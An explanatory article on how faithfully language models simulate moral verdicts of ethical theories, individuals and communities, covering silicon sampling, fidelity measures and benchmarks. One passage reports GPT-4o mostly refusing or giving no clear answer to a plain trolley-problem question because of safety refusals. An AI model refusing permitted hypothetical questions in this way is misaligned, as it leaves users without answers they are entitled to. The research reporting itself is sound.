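# How faithfully language models simulate the moral verdicts of ethical theories and communities

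## What does it mean to simulate a moral verdict?

A user can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for its opinion on a moral question, or tell it to answer as a utilitarian, a Catholic bioethicist or a retired teacher in Singapore would. The second kind of answer is a simulated moral verdict: a judgement, on behalf of somebody or something else, that a particular act or policy is right, wrong, permitted or better than another. Some researchers propose using such verdicts where they would otherwise have to ask people. Whether that is sensible depends on the verdicts' faithfulness, meaning how closely they match those of the theory, person or group simulated.

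### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far, and adds one of the likelier ones. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers train the model to predict how an enormous number of documents continue. Many of those documents record people talking, and predicting the next line of a forum argument well requires some understanding of who is arguing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training therefore leaves a model able to imitate a vast number of characters, real and fictional, which they call personas. If they are right, a model simulates a moral verdict by imitating a persona. Its training text contains utilitarians and bishops, and it continues a text as one of them might.

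After pre-training, a model only continues documents. Developers then post-train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the model's many personas. They are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that models with longer and more intensive post-training may come to resemble personas less. Either way, a present-day model answers moral questions with a character its developers have shaped, and that character's leanings can influence its answers even when it is told to answer as somebody else.

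### Theory prompts and persona prompts

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right. Four are prominent in modern moral philosophy:

- According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being in total, with everyone's counting equally.
- According to Kantian ethics, the best-known form of deontology (duty-based ethics), one may act only on principles one could will as laws for everybody, and may never treat a person merely as a means.
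- According to virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character and practical wisdom would do.
- According to contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) compares how the first three approaches judge lying. A deontologist considers a lie wrong in itself. A utilitarian thinks it justified when the truth would hurt someone, and a virtue ethicist may try to balance truthfulness against the virtue of sparing others harm. A contractualist would ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a rule that allowed such lies.

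A theory prompt tells the model to reason and decide according to one of these theories. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. A theory prompt for this case might read: "You are an ethics expert guided by utilitarianism. Should the lever be pulled? Answer yes or no, and explain." In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a prompt with much the same wording.

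A persona prompt describes a person or a member of a group instead. For the same dilemma, it could be "You are a 58-year-old married woman and a citizen of Singapore. You have two children, speak Malay at home and are Muslim. Should the lever be pulled? Answer as this person would." This example is based on the prompt in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* by Lam, Voo and Ma (2026). They filled in 14 characteristics, including occupation, class and parents' education, from each of 2,012 real participants in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They also described a researcher's visit in 2020 before asking how justifiable things like divorce, bribery and euthanasia are.

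Theory prompts differ considerably in how much detail they give the model. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and posed each one under five theories, with the model in the role of a philosophical scholar. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, wrote a full specification for each participant in a simulated debate on medical ethics. The "Deontologist" has a guiding principle, questions to ask (what is the maxim of this action?), criteria for deciding, and a list of forbidden moves, such as treating consequences as decisive. If a prompt only names the theory, the model has to fill in what Kantian ethics requires, whereas a specification supplies the author's reading of Kant, which may be better or worse than the model's but which readers can inspect.

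### Three targets

A language model can simulate the moral verdict of a theory, a particular person or a community, and the standard of correctness differs in each case.

When a model simulates a theory's verdict, the correct answer is whatever the theory implies about the case, given the facts. Someone has to work this out from the theory's principles, because a poll can't establish it. Philosophers who accept the same theory do not always agree on the result.

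A simulation of a particular person is correct if it gives the verdict that person would give. In principle this is easy to check by asking them, but people do not always repeat their earlier answers, and a simulation should not be expected to match those answers better than they do. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Park and colleagues that allowed for this. A model given a two-hour interview with each person predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own.

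A simulation of a community should match the distribution of its members' answers. The Singaporeans in Lam and colleagues' data rated the death penalty 4.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), with a standard deviation of about three points. A simulation in which every Singaporean answered 5 would come close to the average but badly misrepresent the country, because it would leave out the disagreement.

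Ku and colleagues' figures from a Taiwanese election survey suggest that a model can match a community's overall opinions without predicting those of its individual members. Always guessing the most common answer to a question was correct for 46.6% of individual answers. A statistical model trained on the real answers and given each respondent's demographic details was correct for 47.0%. Details such as age and education added almost nothing to predictions based on the overall popularity of each opinion. So persona prompts built on demographics might reproduce a population's proportions quite well and still be nearly useless for predicting what one member thinks.

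Labels often leave it unclear whether a model should simulate a theory or a community. "Catholic bioethicist" could mean the Church's official teaching applied to medicine, which works like a theory, or the people who do that job, who presumably differ among themselves. Zohny's persona of that name rests on the sanctity of life and the doctrine of the Magisterium, the Church's teaching authority, so it belongs with the theories. "Kantian" has the same ambiguity. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulate the community. They gave models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and doctorates, and compared the simulated answers with the philosophers' own reported beliefs. By that standard, a model can argue flawlessly for a position and still be wrong if the philosopher it is simulating rejects that position.

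### The model's own opinion

These targets all differ from the model's default verdict, which is the answer it gives when nobody has told it whom to simulate. The default can vary with the wording of the question and even the date. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem to four OpenAI models that have since been superseded. Asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time, down from 30% nine days earlier, and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. Asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. Himmelreich concludes that the 14% figure reflected safety refusals triggered by the request for advice, not duty-based ethics. In the footbridge case, where the only way to save five people is to push someone into the trolley's path, GPT-4o never answered yes under any of four wordings,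 so the 99% figure doesn't show that it is utilitarian.

A model's default verdicts can carry over into its simulation of a theory. Ding and colleagues ran 14 models through 27 variants of the trolley problem. On average, the models pulled the lever 66% of the time with no theory in the prompt, 82% with utilitarianism and 63% with deontology. The deontology result may be close to the default because the variants came from a humorous website, and in several of them pulling the lever sacrifices only money or a painting, so a deontologist might well pull it. But in 14% of the deontology answers, the highest rate for any of the ten framings, the explanation contradicted the choice. This looks more like models giving their usual verdicts in Kantian terms. The percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because Ding and colleagues compared the verdicts with public votes, not with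 what each theory implies.

Agreement between a simulation and its target is weak evidence of faithful simulation when the model would have given the same verdict by default. The informative cases are those where the target's verdict differs from the model's default.

### Where silicon sampling came from

Polling models in place of people began with American politics rather than ethics. Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced it in *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), using OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. For each real respondent to several large US surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as race, gender, age, party, ideology and churchgoing, and had GPT-3 complete it. To simulate a vote, for instance, they recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name as the ending of a sentence about how the speaker had voted. They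 called the resulting set of answers a silicon sample.

The reason for borrowing real backgrounds is statistical. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model left to itself will give answers that reflect the wrong mix of people. Write V for a vote and B for a background. The share of the population that votes a certain way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

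summed over all backgrounds. Argyle and colleagues took P(B), how common each background is, from a nationally representative survey, and asked the model only for P(V | B), how people of a given background vote. The method corrects the mix. It does nothing to correct the model's picture of any one group, and if that picture is a stereotype the silicon sample will inherit it.

"Out of One, Many" introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model's output mirror those in human groups. The paper sets four criteria for it.

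| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Social science Turing test | Readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones |
| Backward continuity | Readers can infer the respondent's background from the answers |
| Forward continuity | The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content |
| Pattern correspondence | Ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the answers as they do in human data |

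"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical thresholds for its criteria, but calls for repeated evidence on each one across different data and groups. GPT-3 did well by these standards. When hired readers saw lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, they judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by people. GPT-3 put the Republican share of the 2012 presidential vote at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among survey respondents. Its estimate for 2020 was further off, at 47.2% compared with 41.2%. Simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 or above in all three elections studied, though the match was poor for voters with no party leaning.

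The backstories included party and ideology, which together nearly determine how an American votes, and GPT-3 struggled with the people whose votes they don't predict. Moral opinions seldom have such strong predictors. Argyle and colleagues also said that they were not trying to match individuals. Their study is now best read as the origin of a method. Lam and colleagues found 75 preprints from 2023 to mid-2026 that used silicon sampling substantively, and their own trial with GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than GPT-3, led them to advise great caution.

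### What people want the simulations for

The most modest proposal is to try out a survey on a model before paying people to take it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes pretesting and pilot studies as the main uses suggested in marketing research. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 in GPT-3 fees for their word-list experiment. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because the final results still come from human respondents.

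Advising ethics committees requires more of a simulation. Zohny points out that such committees are slow, and that each one meets with a single mix of viewpoints, so nobody learns what a different mix would have decided. Zohny's system, ADEPT, has six personas debate a policy and vote on it. In the published trial, they debated how a group of English hospitals should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. A committee could use the transcript to find arguments it had overlooked, and these may be useful even if a real Kantian would not make them. But the vote is informative only if the personas vote as the views they represent would require.

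Two of Zohny's personas, a disability-rights advocate and an intensive-care nurse, represent people with a stake in the decision. Such a simulation could stand in for stakeholders who are absent. An unfaithful verdict would then attribute to them an opinion they do not hold, and they would not be there to correct it.

The most ambitious idea is to supply an AI system with the verdicts of several theories or communities and have it weigh them. Shi and Haupt see a danger for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend. Professional philosophers disagree about ethics, so a model that simulates them as agreeing would give the system a false consensus. Working examples are still rudimentary. *Where Paths Split* (2026), a study of how to control moral reasoning in language models, includes a prompt that assigns percentage weights to deontology and utilitarianism and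 has the model settle close cases in favour of the heavier one. Even an exact weight, such as 40% for deontology, achieves little if the verdict the model attributes to deontology is really its own.

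## How can one tell whether a simulation is faithful?

A simulation can be right in one respect and wrong in another. A silicon sample might have the right average opinion of euthanasia but too few people at either extreme. Or it might have the right number of people at every point on the scale but nobody whose opinions, taken together, resemble a real person's. Researchers therefore use several tests, some much easier to pass than others. Most of them suit communities better than ethical theories, because a theory has no average or spread of opinion. For a theory, one can check only the verdicts and the reasons.

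### Averages, distributions and spread

The easiest test is to compare a model's average answers with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models, all now outdated, mirrored people's judgements of 30 moral scenarios but missed distinctions that people find obvious. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The models also missed the difference between traps for stray cats, which people condemned, and traps for rats, which people accepted. The 30 scenarios may have resembled ones in the models' training text, in which case agreement on them is weak evidence about new cases.

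An average also hides disagreement, as with Singaporeans' views of the death penalty. If half a community rates an act 1 on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5. A simulation in which half the respondents answer 5 and half answer 6 has the same average.

Comparing the full distribution of answers would catch this. Write Q for the number of questions and d for a distance between two distributions, running from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measure the per-question mismatch as

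D = (1/Q) Σ d(simulated answers to q, human answers to q),

summed over all questions q. The choice of d makes a difference. A common one, the Jensen–Shannon distance, depends on how far the two groups use the same options. In the example it is 1, because no simulated answer coincides with a human one, and it would still be 1 if the simulated respondents had answered 2 and 9. The earth mover's distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the average number of steps by which one would have to move the simulated answers along the scale to reproduce the human ones (divided by the length of the scale, if it has to stay below 1). That is four steps for the simulation that answers 5 and 6, but only one for the simulation that answers 2 and 9. For a moral scale this seems the better description, though it makes no sense for options without an order, such as a choice of religion.

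If D were exactly zero, the spread of the answers would be right too. In practice it never is, and D alone doesn't show whether the simulated answers are in the wrong place or merely too close together. So Williams and colleagues calculate the spread separately, as

V = (1/Q) Σ (variance of the answers to q) / (length of the scale)²,

and compare V for the simulated and the human group. In the example V is 0.25 for the humans, the largest possible value, and 0.003 for the simulation.

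Real simulations do better than that, but in many of them the answers vary less than human answers do. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since rerun with Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt contained only demographic details, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of that of the human answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed simulations from four earlier projects and found typical figures of 63%, 58%, 49% and 99%. The 99% comes from the "Out of One, Many" data, which were generated with GPT-3, the oldest of the four models.

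A simulation can produce the right distribution of answers but attribute them to the wrong people. As Ahn and colleagues point out, shuffling the simulated answers to a question among the respondents would not change the average or the distribution.

### How the answers go together

If people who care a great deal about family also tend to value respect for authority, a faithful silicon sample should show the same link, and about as strongly. This can be checked by calculating correlations across individual respondents. Simulated people are too consistent, so knowing one of their opinions makes the others too easy to guess. In Park and colleagues' human data, the average strength of the correlation between two questions was 0.12, compared with 0.36 in the simulation from demographic details. A single underlying dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in the human answers and 43% in the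 simulated ones. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar excess, 0.36 against 0.22, in simulations of a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees.

Williams and colleagues averaged the answers to each of 193 questions within ten groups, such as Germans, women and liberals. They then calculated how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across the groups, and compared these correlations with the human ones. They tested both persona prompts and a model fine-tuned (trained further) on Reddit posts by members of each group. The fine-tuned model matched the answer distributions better and the persona prompts did marginally better on correlations, but neither reproduced the human pattern. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) likewise found that correlation patterns differed despite high average agreement. A good result on an easy measure therefore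 doesn't guarantee a good result on a harder one.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) gives a short proof that the group method can't detect whether each simulated respondent's answers fit together as a real person's would. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members may combine one person's view of abortion with another's view of taxation, but it leaves the group averages, and therefore the correlation score, unchanged. When Kumagae and Kaneko drew every answer independently from the human frequencies in each group, the resulting respondents scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, close to the 0.995 that two halves of the real sample scored against each other.

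Correlations across individuals would expose that kind of jumble, but each one compares only two questions. Suppose two groups of four people answer three yes/no questions, with 1 for yes. The members of one group answer 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the members of the other answer 111, 100, 010 and 001. In both groups, half the members say yes to each question, and the correlation between any two questions is zero. Yet nobody in the first group gives the same three answers as anybody in the second.

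### What counts as a good score

The standard for a simulation is how consistently people repeat their own verdicts. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) measured this by asking 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asking again about a week later with the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the act to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals ranged from 8% to 20% of ratings, depending on the dilemma. The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66.

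Figures like these give the human ceiling, which is a benchmark more than a strict maximum. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on reliability, because some people will have changed their minds. A simulation could also exceed this ceiling because both answers in a retest contain chance variation, whereas a simulation that predicted somebody's settled opinion would add none of its own. If all the changes Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong saw were random, such a simulation could reach a correlation of √0.66, or about 0.81.

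The ceiling also differs from question to question. Across 68 questions in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), the model tended to do worse where people were less consistent. A poor score on one dilemma may therefore be due more to the dilemma than to the model. For a whole community, the equivalent of a retest is comparing two human samples of the same size. The two rarely match exactly, because their members are picked by chance.

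A simulation can come quite close to the ceiling without using any information about the individuals it simulates. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, after two weeks. The simulation based on demographic details matched 60.4% of their answers, or 76% of the ceiling. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of the ceiling, so demographic details added next to nothing, as in the Taiwanese election survey.

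This is why a simulation needs a simple statistical baseline beside it. Ahn and colleagues' baseline predicts that everyone will give the average answer of the other participants. It beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy. In the one dataset with repeated answers, people scored 81.6 against their own earlier answers, the baseline 75.6 and the model 72.7. To remove the credit a model gets for knowing the average opinion, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human average for each question from both the real answers and the predictions, and correlate what remains:

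de-meaned R² = [corr(answer − average, prediction − average)]².

A model that gave every person the average answer would have no variation between people to correlate. The language models scored between 1.8% and 10.8%. In the dataset with repeated answers, the model scored 5.3%, while a perfect predictor could have reached 61.2% because the rest is noise.

This baseline requires the human answers that the simulation is supposed to replace, but an old survey can often supply them. Guessing the most common answers from the 2022 General Social Survey was right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions it shared with Park and colleagues' study. Even when no old survey exists, the baseline shows how much of a published score comes from knowing what most people think. That knowledge is enough for somebody who wants only a community's average opinion and doesn't need to predict its individual members.

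A tougher baseline is the Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the frequency of each answer and approximates the correlation between each pair of questions. It uses no information about what the questions mean. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models fill in the Lithuanian questionnaires, whose 68 questions concern attitudes to work. They combined six properties of the answers, including distributions, correlations and demographic differences, into one score. The best language model scored 0.81, a copula fitted to other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the employees being simulated scored 0.89.

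### Whole answer profiles

Testing whether the members of a silicon sample resemble the people they would replace means comparing answer profiles, each consisting of one respondent's answers to all the questions. Suppose four humans answer four yes/no questions 1111, 1110, 0000 and 0001 (1 for yes, 0 for no), and four simulated respondents answer 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. In both groups, half the respondents say yes to each question, so each question's average, distribution and spread match. But the humans form two camps, one saying yes to all or nearly all the questions and the other saying no, while every simulated respondent says yes exactly twice.

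Let the distance between two profiles be the share of questions on which they differ.

| Human | Distance to nearest simulated respondent | Distance to nearest other human |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 1110 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0000 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 0001 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The worst-covered humans are 2/4 away from the nearest simulated person, though every human is only 1/4 away from another human. The gap is the first distance divided by the second, which is 2.

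Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap (RCG) applies this idea to real surveys:

RCG is the 95th percentile of the distances from each human to the nearest simulated respondent, divided by the 95th percentile of the distances from each human to the nearest other human.

The measure uses the 95th percentile instead of the maximum so that a few people with unusual answers don't determine the result. On rating scales, the distance between two answers increases with the number of points between them. A gap of 1 means the simulated respondents cover the community as well as a second human sample would.

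One can also run the calculation in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest human. Kumagae and Kaneko call the result the off-support ratio. In the example it is 1, because every simulated respondent is within 1/4 of some human. Each is individually plausible, but none represents the two most uncompromising humans.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies, a survey about voting and party loyalty. Two of the models were small commercial ones from OpenAI and Google, and the other four were open models of various sizes. They sorted the human respondents into groups, such as women in their thirties, using up to eight characteristics, and had each model generate 100 respondents for every group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three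 of the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

| Source of the respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from human answer frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

The independent draws covered the real population better than any of the six models did, though they should have been easy to beat. They are the jumbled respondents again, whose belief in heaven is connected to their belief in God only through the group they belong to.

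The comparison favours the baselines, however, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents they used for testing. When they fitted them to separate people, which was possible only in the larger groups, the copula's gap on the World Values Survey rose from 1.05 to 1.09. The language models still did worse than every baseline, apart from one near-tie between Llama 3.3 70B and the independent draws on the election survey. Even then, the baselines were fitted to real answers from the group in question, which the models didn't have, so the result doesn't make the copula a substitute for a language model where no survey exists. But it does show that the models' respondents are further from real people than respondents generated from answer frequencies and simple correlations.

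The models' gaps are partly due to errors in how often they give each answer. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to match the human frequencies on every question, the gaps on the World Values Survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15. That is better than the independent draws but still worse than the copula, even though the simulated answers now matched the human frequencies very closely on each question.

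Stronger models helped somewhat. On a subset of the groups, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the independent draws on the election survey, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than the smaller Gemini model on the World Values Survey. Both produced respondents who clustered more tightly around typical profiles. Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of at most three, reduced the gap for all six original models on both surveys. Two of the twelve results were then clearly better than the independent draws, the lowest being 1.11 for Gemma 4 12B on the World Values Survey. No setting matched the copula. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test the strongest models now available, or any country but the United States, so their numbers may not hold elsewhere. The results also changed with the prompt and settings, which is a reason to be careful with any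 single score.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Two people who condemn the same act for different reasons may well disagree about another act. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, using 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions. Three people and seven models judged each case, with the models giving their own verdicts rather than simulating anyone else's. In three of the five types of case, both also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. The human annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, so these models had little room to improve on verdicts alone.

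The models could agree with the annotators on a verdict but differ on the reason. In one case, somebody says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model classed it as morally wrong. The models had apparently reacted to the theft, which is not what the question was about.

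To see whether such cases form a pattern, Machidon and colleagues calculate how often a group gives each reason, as a share of all the reasons it gives:

share of reason r = (times the group chose r) / (all its choices of reasons).

The average absolute difference between the models' shares and the human shares measures how far their reasons diverge. In cases about excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When annotators cited a moral principle in these cases, they most often cited the duty to keep promises, which the models mentioned much less.

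The overlap between two judges' reasons in a single case is harder to interpret. Machidon and colleagues measure it by dividing the number of principles both judges chose by the number that either chose. For everyday wrongdoing, the overlap between humans and models was 0.35, but the overlap between one human and another was only 0.42. The three leading models overlapped much more with each other, at 0.69. The shift in which reasons the models prefer is better evidence that they differ from humans than the low overlap is.

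*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found a different imbalance by comparing human and model rubrics, which list the points a good answer to a dilemma should cover. It focused on the 100 dilemmas where the human rubrics had the most points missing from the models' rubrics. Points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while points that only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem.

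A simulation's stated reasons are worth checking, especially when it simulates a theory. A simulated Kantian who rejects a lie only because it would hurt someone reaches a verdict Kant would accept, but for the wrong reason, and is likely to misjudge a harmless lie. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. The human reasons collected by Machidon and colleagues also can't be treated as universal, because they came from only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background.

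## Can a model judge as a named ethical theory would?

Philosophers who accept the same ethical theory can reach opposite verdicts on the same case. Anyone checking a simulated Kantian therefore has to decide first whose interpretation of Kant it should follow.

### What a theory implies, and who decides

Suppose a murderer knocks at your door and asks whether your friend, who is hiding inside, is at home. The French writer Benjamin Constant argued that nobody owes such a person the truth. Kant replied in a 1797 essay, "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy", that the lie would still be wrong. He held that truthfulness is a duty to humanity in general, because lies weaken the trust on which contracts and rights depend. He also warned that a liar is responsible for whatever follows. If your friend has slipped out, and your lie sends the murderer down the street, where he meets your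 friend and kills him, Kant thought you would share the blame for the death.

Many modern Kantians disagree with Kant about this. In "The Right to Lie" (1986), Christine Korsgaard judges the lie by Kant's own test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. She finds that it passes, because a murderer at the door normally hides his purpose and assumes that you don't suspect it. Even if everyone lied to such murderers, they would still believe the lies, because each would think his own secret was safe. Kant's other formula, that one may never treat a person merely as a means, seems to rule the lie out, since the lie manipulates the murderer. Korsgaard concludes that this formula describes an ideal, and that people may depart from it when following it would make them a tool of evil.

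"A Kantian would refuse to lie" is true of Kant but a caricature of Kantians, because many people who call themselves Kantians reject his view on lying.

Utilitarians also disagree among themselves. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. According to act utilitarianism, the surgeon should do whatever produces the most well-being on this occasion, which appears to mean killing the patient. According to rule utilitarianism, the surgeon should follow the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted them. A rule that let surgeons kill patients for their organs would make everyone afraid of hospitals, so under this version the surgeon must not kill the patient. Ding and colleagues' prompt used only the phrase "guided by utilitarianism", which does not specify which version the model should apply.

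The verdict also depends on facts. An act utilitarian who expects the killing to be discovered may well agree with the rule utilitarian that the surgeon should leave the patient alone. Philosophers usually rule this out by stipulating that nobody will ever find out. Everyday dilemmas have no such stipulation, so the model has to estimate the consequences. If its estimates are wrong, it can apply the theory correctly and still reach a verdict that no utilitarian who knew the facts would accept.

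The correct verdict depends on the standard, which can come from the theory's texts and principles, from marking criteria written by experts, or from the answers of people who hold the theory. In the murderer's case, Kant forbids lying in his essay, but his principles, as Korsgaard reads them, give a different answer. Experts might agree on what a Kantian ought to consider without agreeing on what to do. A poll of Kantians would produce a percentage, which a simulation that always refused to lie would match poorly. For a course on the history of philosophy, Kant's text is the sensible standard. If the verdict is meant to represent a living school of thought, its current members' opinions seem more relevant.

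The expected answers used to test a model can themselves oversimplify a theory. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains models on constitutions written for different ethical theories, then tests them with 360 statements that an adherent should accept or reject. It expects a utilitarian to reject the statement that one should always follow precise moral rules, even when this sometimes does more harm than breaking them. An act utilitarian would reject it, but a rule utilitarian might well agree.

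Earlier tests were less closely tied to the theories they named. In 2020, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released ETHICS, the collection from which Machidon and colleagues took their cases. It has sections called "deontology", "utilitarianism" and "virtue", but many of the deontology questions only ask whether an everyday excuse is reasonable, and the utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Because the answer key reflects what ordinary people think, a model can do well on the deontology section without having learned anything about Kant. Zhou and colleagues tied their test more closely to the theories in *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (2023) by instructing models to judge by a stated theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, cite that work as evidence that models can follow deontology and utilitarianism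 when the prompt explains them.

### Marking the reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a more careful attempt in *MoReBench*. They recruited 53 specialists in moral philosophy to write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas without favouring any theory. For a separate set, MoReBench-Theory, the specialists wrote criteria for 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism. The last two are very different despite their similar names. Scanlon's theory concerns what people could reasonably reject and gives special weight to whoever has the strongest complaint. Gauthier's concerns the rules that rational, self-interested people would agree on in a bargain.

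The prompt gives the model the theory's name and a paragraph defining it, and the specialists worked from the same definitions. The name and definition settle some disputes within a moral tradition, since naming Bentham's act utilitarianism excludes rule utilitarianism, but they leave others open. The Kantian definition includes both the test of whether everyone could act on a principle and the demand to treat people as ends, but it doesn't mention lying. A model could therefore forbid or permit the lie to the murderer and still follow the definition.

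Each rubric contains at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (essential), and a second specialist reviews it. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then decides whether a response meets each criterion. In a trial on 100 of the theory-neutral dilemmas, it agreed with one human marker slightly better than a second human marker did. The score is

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria satisfied) / (total weight of all the criteria),

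ignoring minus signs. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.

In one of the theory-neutral dilemmas, a climber on a Himalayan expedition shows signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must decide whether to turn back or push on for the sake of medical research. A response gets three points for reaching a clear conclusion, whichever way it decides, and another three for not recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind.

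MoReBench-Theory therefore mostly scores reasoning rather than verdicts, so two simulated Kantians could disagree about whether to lie to the murderer at the door and both score 80. Chiu and colleagues intended this, because they think a real dilemma has more than one defensible answer. However, their instructions let a specialist specify the answer in some cases, such as when all reasonable arguments lead to it.

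Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They graded both the final answers and the traces, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

| Theory | Traces, average | Answers, average | Answers, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 | 70.4 and 81.3 |
| Act utilitarianism (Bentham) | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.4 and 81.8 |
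| Contractualism (Scanlon) | 62.6 | 73.1 | 62.9 and 79.4 |
| Virtue ethics (Aristotle) | 58.0 | 73.5 | 63.6 and 78.5 |
| Contractarianism (Gauthier) | 56.7 | 68.8 | 55.0 and 78.3 |

In the traces, the models did significantly better on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning than on virtue ethics and contractarianism. Chiu and colleagues suggest that academic writing contains more of the first two, or that post-training favours them. There is little evidence yet for either explanation.

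The traces are probably the wrong place to look for differences between theories. Companies with closed models tend to publish only a summary of the trace, which may leave out considerations the model took into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0 on its traces and 73.4 on its answers, probably because the traces were incomplete rather than because the model reasoned badly. In the answers, which are what a user would read, the gap between Kantian and virtue ethics shrinks from 7.9 points to 3.9. Some of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. Each theory has its own 30 dilemmas and rubrics, so a low score for Gauthier's theory could mean that its dilemmas were harder or that the specialists marked them more strictly.

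Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion. The two Claude models wrote by far the shortest answers and got the lowest overall scores. But length can't fully explain the scores, because GPT-5 scored highest overall with answers about half as long as the largest Qwen3 model's.

The published scores for the five theories include no baseline for answers written without a theory prompt, so readers can't tell how much the prompt contributed. Such an answer might still earn many of the points on the Kantian rubric, because a good general discussion of a dilemma covers duties, consequences and the people affected.

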